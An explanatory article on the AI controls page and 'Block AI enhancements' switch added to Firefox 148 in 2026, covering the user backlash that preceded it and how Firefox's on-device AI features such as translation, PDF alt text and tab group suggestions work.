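# Firefox's switch to block AI features

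## What did Mozilla add to Firefox in February 2026?

In February 2026 Mozilla added a page called "AI controls" to the settings of its Firefox web browser, where people can manage or block the browser's AI features. These features use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other output, such as a summary of a web page or a translation. A switch at the top of the page, "Block AI enhancements", turns off every feature listed there and keeps off any that Mozilla adds later. Below it, each feature has its own menu, so people can keep some and block the rest.

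Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, announced the AI controls page on 2 February in a blog post, Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. The aim, quoted in Help Net Security's *Firefox to let users manage and block AI features*, was "giving people control, no matter how they feel about AI". Mozilla first tried the page in Nightly, the test edition of Firefox that changes every day. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, stef, a product manager on the Firefox team, asked testers whether they could understand the page without help and whether anything on it surprised them. The thread drew 138 replies. The page moved to the Beta edition on 4 February, in build 148.0b11, and was released to the general public on 24 February in Firefox 148, as the first item under "New" in Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). The finished build was available to download on 23 February, according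 to UbuntuHandbook's *Firefox 148.0 is out with Global & Individual AI Toggle Options* (2026).

Mozilla released the first Nightly build of version 148 on 8 December 2025, according to its *Firefox Nightly Release Notes* (2025), eight weeks before Varma announced the version's main new feature. Beta testers then had twenty days to try the page.

Mozilla hurried because users had protested in December against a plan by its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, to turn Firefox into a "modern AI browser". CyberInsider traced the new page to the commitments Enzor-DeMeo made that month about user consent. Mozilla staff and reporters had been calling the promised control a "kill switch", and Thurrott still used the name in its release-day report, *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch*.

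### Mozilla and Firefox

Mozilla consists of a non-profit foundation and the company it owns, the Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox. The browser is free, and Mozilla publishes its source code, so outsiders can see how a feature works or use the code to build their own browser.

TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which uses traffic data from the network company Cloudflare, puts Firefox's share of the worldwide browser market at 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026, against 68.6% for Google's Chrome. Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Edge also rank above Firefox. On desktop computers, the only platform where Mozilla launched AI controls, Firefox's share was 7.4%.

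Firefox's measured share depends heavily on who is counting and what they count. For August 2026, the Cloudflare data gave Firefox 4.17% of all web traffic but 3.63% of requests from humans, because automated programs often present themselves as Firefox or run on it. *Internet Browser Statistics, History and Facts 2026* (Expanded Ramblings, 2026) reports that StatCounter, another measurement firm, put Firefox at 2.62% and Chrome at 66.29% in January, just before the launch. The two firms use different methods, so the difference between January and the third quarter is not evidence of growth.

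### The settings page

To reach the page, a user opens the Firefox menu, chooses Settings and selects AI Controls in the left column. Typing about:preferences#ai into the address bar also opens it, as UbuntuHandbook noted. The switch is at the top of the page, and at launch five features were listed below it: translation of web pages, descriptions of images in PDF files, suggestions for grouping tabs, previews of links, and a sidebar chatbot, which opens an outside company's chatbot in a panel beside the web page.

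Each feature has a drop-down menu, and Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the official help page, defines three states for it:

- **Available**: the user sees the feature and can use it.
- **Enabled**: the user has opted in to the feature.
- **Blocked**: the user neither sees the feature nor can use it, and Firefox removes any model it had downloaded for it.

Testers were confused from the start about the difference between Available and Enabled. In the thread that stef opened, a staff member explained it more clearly than the help page does. An Available feature is visible so that people can discover it, but nothing runs or downloads until they opt in. Tony2077, the tester who had asked, liked the page overall but still expected people to struggle with the distinction.

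Turning on the switch blocks every feature on the list. Users can still change the menu for each feature, for example by setting translation back to Available or Enabled while everything else remains blocked. Features that Mozilla adds later start out blocked for as long as the switch is on. In effect, the switch sets a default that users can override, and a tester named Alarm-Siren proposed labelling it "Default AI enhancement state", with a choice between Available and Blocked.

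Several testers disliked this arrangement. They expected a master switch to grey out everything beneath it, and one wrote that people who want nothing to do with AI need the reassurance of seeing it completely off. Staff replied that someone might want to block AI in general, including future features, but still find translation useful. Someone who turns on the switch and changes nothing else should end up with the same browser under either design, so the only drawback of active menus for them is some doubt about whether AI is fully blocked. Greyed-out menus would have forced someone who wants only translation to choose between giving it up and going without protection against new features.

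Testers also objected to the wording, since a user has to turn something on to turn AI off. The Nightly version of Firefox also asked for confirmation before blocking anything. A tester, Signez, called this a "scare screen" and a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people away from the choice they came to make. The objection has some force, because Firefox can re-download anything that blocking deletes and the user can reverse the block on the same page.

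Despite the complaints, the AI controls page was much better than what it replaced. Before February, people who wanted to get rid of a new AI feature often had to find the right preference themselves. Firefox stores its settings as preferences, each with a name and a value that is often true or false, and users can edit them at about:config, a page for experts. Alarm-Siren, a user with "zero interest in AI stuff", described hunting after each update for the "badly-named" setting that would get rid of the latest feature. The AI controls page has a preference too, browser.preferences.aiControls, which determines whether Firefox offers the page. It is listed in *All versions since Firefox 154*, Mozilla's change list for administrators.

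### What counts as AI on this page

Mozilla uses "AI" more narrowly here than a computer scientist might, to mean generative AI, such as tools that write summaries or suggest names. Mozilla says it designed the AI controls to give people more choice over these newer tools. The controls leave out what the help page calls traditional machine learning, systems that "classify, rank, or personalize an experience", which Firefox has contained for years. *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*, a guide Mozilla published after the release, makes the same distinction.

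Mozilla's definition of an AI feature does not always match users' expectations. One tester pointed out that browsers could translate websites before anyone spoke of generative AI, and asked why translation had become an AI feature. Under Mozilla's definition, translation belongs on the AI settings page because a model produces new text, regardless of how old the feature is. The definition excludes systems that only put existing items in order.

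In the announcement, Varma promised a place to block "generative AI features", and a few lines later described the result as using "Firefox without AI". The first phrase is accurate. Taken literally, the second would mean that the switch also stops ranking and personalisation, but according to Mozilla's help page, it does not.

The features also differ in where the model runs. An on-device model is a file that Firefox downloads and runs on the user's computer, so the text or image need not leave the machine. With a model on a server, the browser sends the content over the internet to a company that runs the model and returns an answer. The sidebar chatbot works this way, so whatever a user types into ChatGPT or Claude there goes to OpenAI or Anthropic, as it would in an ordinary tab.

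On-device models are better for privacy, but they use the device's disk space and processor time. One tester complained that Firefox drove up processor use just to generate names for tab groups. According to Mozilla staff in stef's thread, Firefox downloads a model only when somebody first uses a feature that needs it, and blocking the feature deletes the model, cancels the earlier opt-in and removes the feature's buttons and menu entries. Alarm-Siren asked Mozilla to mark on the page which features run locally and which rely on a server. Somebody worried about privacy would learn more from that label than from the choice between Available and Enabled.

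### What Mozilla promised

In its announcement, Mozilla made three commitments about the switch and the menus. Firefox would have a single place to block current and future generative AI features. With the switch on, users would see no pop-ups or reminders about existing or upcoming AI features. Users' choices would "stay in place across updates", though they could change them at any time.

According to the help page, AI controls will also cover new generative AI features as they are added to Firefox, a firmer commitment than the announcement's. The page also lists limits that the announcement did not mention. The switch does not block AI on the websites people visit or in the search engines they choose, and an extension (an add-on program from another developer) can still use an outside AI service.

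On 24 February, anyone with Firefox 148 could check whether the switch blocked the five listed features. Mozilla's promises about future features and updates can be checked only in later versions. Those promises respond most directly to the December protest, because users like Alarm-Siren were tired of new features appearing with each update. How much the promises matter therefore depends partly on how often Mozilla updates Firefox.

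### Editions and release dates

Firefox comes in four editions. Nightly is the earliest, and Mozilla publishes a new build of it every twelve hours. Beta is more stable and is updated three times a week. Release is the public version that most people have. The Extended Support Release (ESR) gets large new features much less often but, as OMG! Ubuntu (2026) explains, still gets regular security updates, which suits organisations and people who dislike change. The current ESR, 153, is the first based on a version later than 148. The previous one, ESR 140, predates AI controls.

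A feature normally passes through Nightly and Beta before Release. Mozilla's *Firefox 160* (2026) shows the current pace. Work on that version began in Nightly on 11 October 2026, the first Beta followed on 26 October, and the release date was 10 November. Mozilla planned to offer it to only a quarter of users at first, so many users may get a version after its release date.

When AI controls appeared, Mozilla was releasing a new version of Firefox roughly every four weeks. Between versions it issued "dot releases", small updates with an extra number at the end, such as 149.0.2. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, Meehan (2026) told Firefox developers in May that dot releases would become weekly. Firefox 152 then needed as many as six, and Mozilla decided to shorten the main cycle instead. *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (Mozilla, 2026) announced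 a new version every two weeks from 1 September, starting with Firefox 155. Mozilla said this would bring finished work to users sooner but would not double the number of features. It has not committed to keeping the faster cycle permanently.

The dates below come mostly from the release notes that MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, publishes with each Firefox version. The notes used here are *Firefox 149 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) and the matching notes for 150, 152, 153, 155 and 161. The date for 151 follows from the four-week release cycle, which puts it halfway between 150 and 152.

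| Version | Public release in 2026 | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 24 February | First version with AI controls |
| 149 | 24 March | 149.0.2 is a dot release of this version |
| 150 | 21 April | |
| 151 | 19 May | Start of weekly dot releases |
| 152 | 16 June | |
| 153 | 21 July | Basis of the current ESR |
| 155 | 1 September | Start of the two-week cycle |
| 161 | 24 November | Current version in early December |
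| 162 | Due 8 December | In Beta |

Firefox 162 was therefore not yet out on 5 December 2026. Beta users have had it since 23 November, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Beta and Developer Edition Release Notes* (2026), and the Russian technology site OpenNET gave 8 December as the planned release date in *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). Mozilla warns that anything in a Beta may be removed before the final version. Thirteen new versions, 149 to 161, have been released to the public since the switch appeared, and with each one Mozilla could have kept or broken its promises about new features and saved choices.

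## Why did Firefox users object to an AI browser?

Mozilla made those promises to people who had watched AI features arrive in Firefox for about a year. It previewed the sidebar chatbot in late 2024 and shipped it in Firefox 135 in February 2025, according to Thurrott's *Mozilla Announces AI Window for Firefox*. By November 2025 the browser also had the four other features that the AI controls page listed at launch, and the iPhone version had a page summariser, Shake to Summarize. In October Mozilla had announced it was adding Perplexity, an AI "answer engine", as a search option, as ETCentric's *Mozilla Adds AI Opt-In for Firefox, Emphasizing User Choice* noted.

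On 13 November 2025, Mozilla announced a larger AI feature, AI Window (later renamed Smart Window), in *Introducing AI, the Firefox way*. It would be a third kind of Firefox window, alongside the ordinary and private ones, with an assistant that people could chat with while they browsed. Mozilla described it as "completely opt-in" and opened a waiting list. The same day, Jolie Huang, a senior product manager, started a thread called *Building AI the Firefox way* on Mozilla's community forum to ask what users thought.

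One reply, posted five hours later, read "Short answer: don't." Most of the other replies were longer but made the same point. When a staff member thanked an anonymous user who had signed up for updates, a user named KCK asked whether Mozilla was really replying only to the one person who was excited. eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In 'AI Window' for Firefox Amid User Pushback* (2025) reported the hostility the next day, a month before the protest that made the news.

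### The post of 16 December

Mozilla promoted Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Firefox's general manager, to chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation on 16 December, according to Bloomberg's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025). In *Mozilla's next chapter*, a post on Mozilla's blog that day, he wrote that Mozilla would become "the trusted software company". He meant that people would have control over how its products work, the company would make money in ways that users recognise and value, and Firefox would grow into a wider family of software.

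Users objected mainly to Enzor-DeMeo's statement that Firefox "will evolve into a modern AI browser". The post that set off the demand for an off switch had already said, two paragraphs earlier, that AI "should always be a choice — something people can easily turn off". But he named no switch, gave no date and described no AI features. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* suggested that this lack of detail was perhaps the main sticking point. Readers had to guess what an AI browser was. Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI 'kill switch'* took it to mean that Mozilla would build a counterpart to Opera Neon, a rival's AI browser.

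Angry users went back to Huang's month-old thread. It had 797 replies by 18 December and 932 by 5 January. That day, a user named Devilpants pointed out that the original post had only 25 "kudos", the forum's version of likes. On Reddit, a user published "An open letter to Mozilla's new CEO".

Enzor-DeMeo did not expect the backlash. In an essay eight months later, *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), he recalled telling interviewers before the announcement that the AI features were optional. He wrote that, if asked what could go wrong, he would have put mentioning AI "last on my list". He called the backlash a "gut punch" and said he deserved it.

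### What users objected to

Users often raised privacy, but they meant different things by it. In Huang's thread, devsfan1830 argued that nothing using AI could be "privacy oriented", because companies train the models on data gathered mostly without anyone's knowledge. This objection is to how companies make the models, so it applies even to a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer. Another user feared that an update might lead people to authorise the mining of their documents without realising it. On-device models, which Firefox used for several features, go a long way towards addressing that worry. They do not address it for the sidebar chatbot, and they would not have fully resolved it for the planned assistant. According to Techzine, Mozilla intended to host some of its models in the cloud and take others from large AI companies.

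Some users complained that AI code would bloat Firefox even for people who never used it. ALee wanted AI removed completely "rather than bloating up the browser in the background", and asked for better performance instead. Since Firefox downloads models only on first use, an unused feature should use few resources. But its code is still part of the browser, which bothered some people on principle. Santacos2552 disliked switching things off while "knowing it's still lurking in the code somewhere", and Kinetix242 wanted to be able to build Firefox without any AI features.

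Many users therefore asked Mozilla to put AI into an extension, which people would have to install themselves. Roninbadger argued that this would help Mozilla too, because download counts would show how many people wanted the features, and Mozilla could retire an unpopular add-on without losing users. A more cynical user had already said that Mozilla would not do this because nobody would use the features if they came as an extension.

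Others thought Mozilla was giving up the main reason to choose Firefox. The user armadill0 said Firefox had stood out as one of the few AI-free options and would now be "just one of many browsers". Another user, Dorium, argued that most people use whatever browser came with their computer, so Firefox's users are largely people who went looking for something different. People who are happy with an AI browser already have one, Dorium said, and will not switch to Firefox because it has become similar. Dorium compared the plan to Coca-Cola's release of a drink for people who preferred Pepsi, which Pepsi drinkers didn't need and Coke drinkers didn't like.

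The weak point in this argument is that Firefox already had several AI features in December 2025, including a chatbot it had offered since February. Some of the people who wrote that they had recently left Chrome to get away from AI had therefore moved to another browser that had it. Perhaps they cared less about having no AI than about being able to ignore it easily, and the phrase "AI browser" suggested that it would soon be harder to ignore.

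The open letter on Reddit was mostly about neglect. Its author argued that Firefox needed working features and leaders who listened. In the extracts quoted in Tangermann's *After Outcry, Firefox Promises "Kill Switch" That Turns Off All AI Features*, the author found it ironic that a post about "agency and choice" included so little about user feedback, and accused Mozilla of "struggling to implement and support basic features". The author added that Firefox did not need to become Google or Microsoft to succeed, and that people loved it because it was neither. PhoneArena's *Firefox will soon get an AI kill switch* summarised the demand as a call to work on features that matter.

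Users on Mozilla's own forum named features they wanted instead of AI. A user called 51Cards had wanted for years to choose where tabs went, and still could not. They were also reminded of Pocket, a service that Mozilla had built into the browser and has since closed. Another user missed configurable keyboard shortcuts and mouse gestures, and a third asked Mozilla to work through the forum's top-voted ideas. None of them could show that a given feature was missing because of AI, and Mozilla did not publish how it divided its developers' time. An off switch does not address this complaint, and arguably makes it slightly worse, because somebody has to build and maintain the switch. A user called glyph described the problem as "an issue of governance" and objected to Mozilla developing these features at all.

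Finally, some people objected to generative AI itself. The fullest statement came from cgranade, who called Mozilla's adoption of AI a betrayal of the open web and wrote that companies had built the technology on "stolen labor". According to cgranade, it also did great environmental damage, did not work as promised, and filled the web with spam and disinformation. In the same post, cgranade tied the industry to fascist and eugenicist movements. Rookdaw, who lived in an area with a severe drought, was concerned about the water that data centres use.

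Hidde, a blogger who used to work at Mozilla, made a calmer version of this case at the end of December. Hidde found most of Firefox's AI features sensible, particularly translation and the use of local models, and welcomed the off switch, but argued that turning AI off in one's own browser does not protect other people. Hidde's examples included students who stop reading anything long, people pushed towards extremism by biased summaries, and electricity grids that give priority to data centres. It is unclear whether Firefox's modest tools contribute to these harms, and a model that suggests names for tab groups seems unlikely to cause any of them. Still, an off switch only addresses the concerns of users who don't want AI in their own browser, not the objection that nobody should be building it.

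### Why "optional" did not reassure people

Mozilla had said from the start that AI Window would be opt-in. A few users believed this. JohnyGalt thought there was a huge difference between forcing AI on people and offering a tool they could ignore, and mainly cared whether Mozilla would keep its promises. Many more did not believe the promises would last. Entity411 expected Mozilla to treat users' silence as consent "months or years down the line" and then turn the features on anyway.

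Part of this distrust came from experience with AI in Firefox. In the same thread, tmich3a described finding an AI option in a tab's right-click menu despite having turned off all AI. glaive1976 said they could have put up with the new features if Mozilla had tied them to a single checkbox and kept that setting after every update.

Other objections came from existing distrust of Mozilla. On the day of Enzor-DeMeo's post, a Firefox user of some twenty years opened a thread on Mozilla's support site, *Please Stop Compromising User Trust and Utilizing AI*, which connected the AI plan to Mozilla's February 2025 terms of use. For squarepeg, who had been angry since Mozilla dropped its old assurance about never selling user data, AI was the last straw. An interview that Enzor-DeMeo gave to The Verge around his appointment added to the distrust. In reactions collected in *New Mozilla CEO* (Tsai,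 2025), one commenter suspected that Mozilla had at least considered getting rid of ad blockers, but admitted to reading between the lines. People who already suspected Mozilla of seeking money at their expense were unlikely to interpret "AI browser" charitably.

### Mozilla's case for AI

Mozilla did need money from somewhere other than Google. It earns its income from search partnerships, mostly with its competitor Google, and Firefox had fallen from more than 30% of the browser market to low single digits, as Fortune (2024) reported two years before the switch appeared. According to Techzine, Google paid Mozilla roughly half a billion dollars a year to be Firefox's default search engine. The US Department of Justice had questioned such payments on antitrust grounds, so Mozilla had reason to fear that a court might end them.

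In his post, Enzor-DeMeo wrote openly that Mozilla's plan for the next three years meant "diversifying revenue beyond search" and building "new revenue engines". He also wrote that AI was changing how people search. Mozilla depends on search revenue, and if people put their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine, being the default search engine in Firefox may be worth less to Google.

He did not explain how AI features would bring in money. AI companies might pay for a place in Firefox, as Google does, or users might pay for an assistant, but the post contains neither plan. The financial argument is therefore a good explanation of why Mozilla felt it had to act, but a much weaker one of why it should turn to AI.

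Competition partly explains why Mozilla pursued an AI browser. OpenAI had launched the browser ChatGPT Atlas, and Perplexity had Comet. Neowin's *New Mozilla CEO aims to build the "world's most trusted software company"* reported that Enzor-DeMeo saw the browser as AI's next battleground. In its November announcement, Mozilla had complained that browsers from AI companies force people to use AI all the time or not at all, and had argued that "standing still while technology moves forward" would help nobody. It wanted an independent browser to have some influence over how AI became part of the web.

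Even opponents of the plan conceded some of this. Alex Kontos, who maintains Waterfox, a browser built from Firefox's source code, responded to the December post by ruling out AI in Waterfox. But in *No AI Here*, Kontos (2025) acknowledged the "existential pressure" on Mozilla and wrote that AI browsers were outcompeting it. Sarah Jamie Lewis called the plan a terrible idea that had probably put Firefox's future at risk for good, but allowed that it might be the only way to keep an independent browser going.

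Some people like these tools, and Anil Dash, a writer who had just hosted Mozilla's annual festival, made their case a month before Enzor-DeMeo's post. In *I know you don't want them to want AI, but…*, Dash (2025) argued that hundreds of millions of people use the main AI tools every day, many of them by choice, and that regulars on technical forums tend to forget this. Dash compared the situation to the early 2000s, when Internet Explorer users were overwhelmed by pop-up advertisements. Firefox's supporters offered those users a safer browser instead of telling them they deserved the pop-ups for using bad software. By the same reasoning, someone who hates AI should still want Firefox to protect friends and relatives who use ChatGPT.

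This is a better argument than the one about standing still, because Mozilla would be doing something its competitors are not. It also partly avoids Dorium's objection, since the aim would be to protect people who use AI anyway, whatever they think of their present browser. But Dash offered no evidence that these people would move to Firefox.

Some Firefox users did want the features. KL1, who found AI "genuinely helpful", liked being able to switch between search engines in Firefox and hoped to do the same with chatbots. Such supporters were very rare in the thread, but the thread is a poor guide to Firefox users as a whole. It eventually reached 943 replies, while Firefox had about 200 million monthly users by Techzine's figure, or roughly 210,000 users per reply. People who are content with a product seldom create a forum account to say so, whereas several of the protesters created one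 to complain. The replies are good evidence of what the objectors thought and how strongly they felt, but not of what share of users agreed. Neither "nobody wants this" nor Dash's guess that only "a tiny percentage" would want an off switch was based on a count.

People can also use AI while distrusting it. In his August 2026 essay, Enzor-DeMeo cited a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, while 59% were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Many people evidently belong to both groups. A browser maker could take that as a reason to offer AI with strong controls, which is roughly what Mozilla ended up doing.

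### The promise of a kill switch

Enzor-DeMeo answered the open letter in the comments on Reddit. According to Maruccia in *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback*, he argued that browsers have to please every kind of internet user. He promised, "A real kill switch is coming in Q1 of 2026."

The next day Jake Archibald, who leads Mozilla's work with web developers, wrote on the social network Mastodon that Firefox would have an option to "completely disable all AI features". The switch would remove them and never show them again. Archibald wrote that staff had been calling it the AI kill switch internally, but that it would surely ship with "a less murderous name". Mozilla released it as "Block AI enhancements" five weeks before the end of the quarter.

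Archibald also repeated that all AI features would be opt-in, which annoyed people further. One Reddit user quoted by Tangermann replied that if the official control was a kill switch, the features were "clearly opt-out" and Mozilla should stop calling them opt-in. Mozilla called a feature opt-in if it did nothing until somebody chose to use it, whereas the critics took the term to mean that the feature's button would not appear until somebody asked for it.

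### Was the switch already planned?

Some users believed Mozilla would never have built the switch without the outcry. On 18 December, one pointed out in Mozilla's forum that the settings for disabling AI had existed in about:config for months, and said there was talk of an easy switch only "because of the howling".

The December protest cannot have been the origin of the switch, because Mozilla was already working on it in November. In a forum post on 13 November, Huang promised that Mozilla would "soon provide additional settings" to control how AI is used in Firefox, "or not". Six hours later a user asked instead for "A single setting, easily found" to remove every trace of generative AI. The next morning, 32 days before Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive, Mozilla staff replied, "We hear you", and said they were "actively working on a single, easy switch" so that people would not have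 to use about:config.

Complaints from users may still have prompted Mozilla to create the switch. When Huang promised new settings, Huang said Mozilla had heard from many people who would rather have no AI in their browser. The first known mention of a single switch was in a reply to a complaint, and it used similar wording. Staff may already have had the design ready, or they may have settled on it overnight; "actively working" is consistent with both. Users were pressing Mozilla in both months, and the user who wrote about the howling was wrong mainly about when it started.

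Enzor-DeMeo's later account is not entirely consistent. In his August 2026 essay he wrote that "one of my first decisions as Mozilla's CEO" was to build the switch. In the same essay, he also called it a feature "we expedited post-announcement, not just because of the backlash", but also because he was getting tired of AI popping up everywhere. Expediting the switch implies that Mozilla already planned to build it, which fits the November posts but conflicts with a literal reading of the first quote. He may have meant that he decided to prioritize the switch. He was head of Firefox in November, so he could well have approved it in that job.

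"Not just because of the backlash" also implies that the backlash was one of the reasons. Mozilla said something similar when it announced AI controls in February. It said that "listening to our community" and its own commitment to choice had led it to build them, in a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features* (2026).

Complaints about the earlier AI features probably led Mozilla to plan the switch by mid-November, and the December protest probably made it a higher priority and forced the company to name a date. It is hard to say how much the protest sped up the switch, because Mozilla had said in November only that it would come "soon".

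## Which AI features could be blocked at launch, and how do they work?

In February 2026, the switch covered five features. Four run on the user's computer: page translation, alt text for images in PDFs, tab group suggestions, and key points in link previews. The fifth, the sidebar chatbot, sends text to an outside company.

### Running a model on the user's computer

A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model on examples. To use it, Firefox also needs an inference engine, a program that uses those numbers to compute an output from an input, such as a sentence.

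According to *Architecture*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for Firefox developers, Firefox first checks whether it already has the model on disk. If not, it downloads the file from Mozilla's server or from one of several approved accounts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It then runs the engine that runs the model in a process separate from the rest of the browser, with as few privileges as the job allows. Engines can use a lot of memory, and the separation keeps the user's tabs open if one crashes. Translation has its own engine, which runs in the same process.

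Mozilla can replace the model behind a feature without updating Firefox, so the feature's output can change between releases. According to Mozilla's *Models management*, a document included with the Firefox 148 source code, the browser fetches a settings record that names the model and version for each feature. When Mozilla changes the version in that record, users' browsers download the new model.

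Firefox also downloads some of the engines only on first use, which keeps the installer small. But the standard build includes llama.cpp, an open-source engine for language models. The forum users who disliked having AI code "lurking" in the browser were right that it is there, though it can't generate text without a model.

Users can see which AI models Firefox has downloaded by typing about:addons into the address bar and choosing On-Device AI. According to Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox*, that page lists each model with its size and purpose, and has a button to remove it. If On-Device AI does not appear in the menu, neither Firefox nor any extension is using an optional model on that computer.

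### Page translation

When somebody opens a page in a foreign language, Firefox identifies the language with CLD2, a detector built into the browser. If Firefox has a suitable translation model, an icon appears in the address bar, and the user clicks it to start the translation. Firefox then downloads the model if necessary, uses it to translate the page's text, and replaces the original with the translation. After the download, translation works offline.

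Each translation model works in only one direction, so English to Spanish and Spanish to English are separate downloads. The English-to-French model was about 20 MiB, according to Mozilla's *Experimenting with local alt text generation in Firefox Nightly* (2024).

Mozilla does not have a model for every pair of languages, so Firefox translates some pairs through English. Mozilla's *Overview of Translations* gives the example of Spanish to French, where one model translates the page into English and another translates the English into French. Firefox uses no other language as a bridge and never chains more than two models. This saves Mozilla from training hundreds of models, but the user has to download a second model and the translation is less accurate. For example, Spanish and French both distinguish a formal "you" from an informal one, but English doesn't, so the distinction is lost in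 the English text and the French may use the wrong form.

Firefox's translation engine came out of Bergamot, an EU-funded research project to make translation models small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Mozilla's *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (2022) describes the feature when it was still an extension. Many of the December protesters wanted all AI in Firefox to be offered that way.

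Mozilla's translation team trains its models entirely on publicly available data, a team member explained in *Firefox just got better for Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers on Android*. There is less of that data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for European languages, which made good models harder to build. The policy partly answers devsfan1830's objection that companies gather training data without anyone's knowledge, since outsiders can inspect public data. The people who wrote the text may still not have agreed to this use.

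### Alt text for images in PDFs

Alt text is a short written description of an image, which a screen reader can read aloud to someone who can't see it. Firefox's built-in PDF viewer lets people insert images into a PDF, and this feature drafts alt text for each one.

Mozilla's *Add alt text to images in your PDFs using Firefox* says users must first open the AI controls page and set "Image alt text in Firefox PDF viewer" to Enabled. Firefox also has to download the model, which can take a few minutes on a slow connection. The user then opens a PDF, clicks the image button and picks a picture. Firefox passes the picture's pixels to the model, and a few seconds later a one-sentence description appears in a text box for the user to correct and save. The image, the PDF and the description all stay on the computer.

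If a user clicks "Not Now" instead of "Save", Firefox still adds the automatic description to the PDF and then shows a "Review alt text" button. People who read the PDF outside Firefox get the words "Created automatically" before the description until somebody edits it. Blind readers may therefore get an unchecked description, but they can tell that it was generated automatically.

The model has two parts. A Vision Transformer, an image-analysis model, converts the picture into numbers. DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of an old OpenAI language model, then turns those numbers into a sentence. Together they have 182 million parameters. The file is under 200 MB, and Windows Report's *Hands-On Firefox AI* put the download at 180 MB. Mozilla trained the model on COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 labelled images, and could retrain it in less than a day on one machine.

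A model this small makes mistakes. When Mozilla tried it on a photograph of a birthday cake with candles, its description captured the important part but was less accurate than a human annotator's. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o described the same picture in a long paragraph that covered the cherries on the cake and a woman's grey turtleneck, which Mozilla considered overwhelming for alt text. When limited to one sentence, GPT-4o still gave more detail than Firefox's model, but using it would have meant sending the picture to a server.

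Adam Fishman, Mozilla's vice president of product, used this feature to argue against rejecting all AI. In Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*, he asked listeners who wanted no AI anywhere to imagine being blind and needing descriptions that most people never write. His point about need is fair, since a 2022 survey that Mozilla cited found that nearly half of images on the web had no alt text. But the feature that Mozilla launched helps a blind reader only if the person who inserted the picture was using Firefox's PDF editor and had turned the feature on. It doesn't describe images on the web or images that were already in a PDF when the user opened it. Fishman's argument would be much stronger if Mozilla extended the feature to existing images in PDFs and to ordinary browsing, as it said in 2024 that it wanted to do.

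Mozilla is also still rolling out the feature, so some people may not have it yet. It requires users to leave "remote improvements", a separate Firefox setting, switched on.

### Tab group suggestions

Firefox has let people collect tabs into named, coloured groups since early 2025. The AI feature suggests a name for a new group and other open tabs that might belong there. The user creates a group and clicks the suggestion button in the pop-up that appears. The first click downloads two models, one for suggesting names and one for suggesting tabs.

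Mozilla's *Under the hood* explains that Firefox names a tab group by first looking for words that are common in the titles of the grouped tabs and rare in the titles of the other tabs. If somebody groups five pages about a trip to Boston while also reading the news, "Boston" will score highly and "the" will not. Firefox then gives a language model the top three words and the full titles of three randomly chosen pages from the group, and the model returns a short label, such as "Boston Travel". Mozilla aimed for one or two words because its interviews showed that people name their groups that way.

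Mozilla shrank a version of Google's T5 language model from 1 GB to 57 MB. It first trained a much smaller model to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation, and removed some of its layers. Then it stored each parameter in one byte instead of four. Mozilla reported only a modest loss of accuracy.

To train the naming model without using anyone's browsing history, Mozilla defined a set of typical users, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 make up pages they might open and suggest names for groups of those pages. Staff corrected the first 300 names by hand and used them as examples for the rest, more than 10,000. The feature never contacts OpenAI when it runs, but Mozilla used an OpenAI model to build it, so someone who objects to how AI companies make their models could reasonably object to this one too.

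The second task, finding related tabs, uses a model called MiniLM. It converts each title into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, in such a way that titles on similar subjects get similar lists. Firefox then compares each ungrouped tab with a tab that the user has already put in the group, and estimates the probability that they belong together. Written out, the calculation looks roughly like this:

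P = σ(w₁ · sim(tab title, group name) + w₂ · sim(tab title, grouped tab's title) + w₃ · sim(tab address, grouped tab's address))

Here "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are, and each w is a weight that determines how much that comparison counts. The sigmoid function σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Firefox suggests the tabs that score above a threshold, up to a maximum of ten in a 2025 version of the source code. The same code discards two labels that the naming model can produce, "none" and "adult content".

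Mozilla chose the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, using more synthetic data from OpenAI. This approach did 18% better than its first, which sorted tabs into clusters, and was faster for the few people who keep thousands of tabs open. The median user of the feature had about 25 tabs open.

According to Mozilla's technical account, the tab suggestions come from a classifier, which scores existing tabs rather than generating anything. Mozilla's help page for AI controls attributes the suggestions to generative AI, but the classifier is close to what the same page calls traditional machine learning. Mozilla probably put both halves of the feature under one menu because users see them in the same pop-up. Mozilla's *How to use AI-enhanced tab groups* adds that Firefox reads the tabs' descriptions as well as their titles, and does all of this on the user's device.

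### Key points in link previews

A link preview is a small card that describes a web page before the user opens it. Mozilla first offered it as an experiment in Firefox 138 and began a gradual release in version 142. An optional AI feature adds up to three "key points" from the page to the card.

Readers can preview a link by holding the mouse button down on it for about a second, or by right-clicking it and choosing Preview Link. Firefox then requests the page from the website, using the reader's own computer. Mozilla's *Exploring on-device AI link previews in Firefox* describes a version in which this request carries no cookies, so the website can't tell whether the reader has an account. Firefox reads the text of the page without running its scripts. The request includes a marker identifying it as a Firefox AI preview, which site owners can use to decide what Firefox may preview.

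The card then shows the article's title, a description, a picture and an estimated reading time. Firefox takes most of this from the tags that websites already include for link cards on social media. The reader has to opt in to get key points as well, and Mozilla's *Preview webpages in Firefox with link preview* warns that this downloads a language model and needs at least 3 GB of available memory. The model, SmolLM2-360M, has about 360 million parameters and takes up 369 MB. It is the largest of the launch models whose sizes Mozilla has given.

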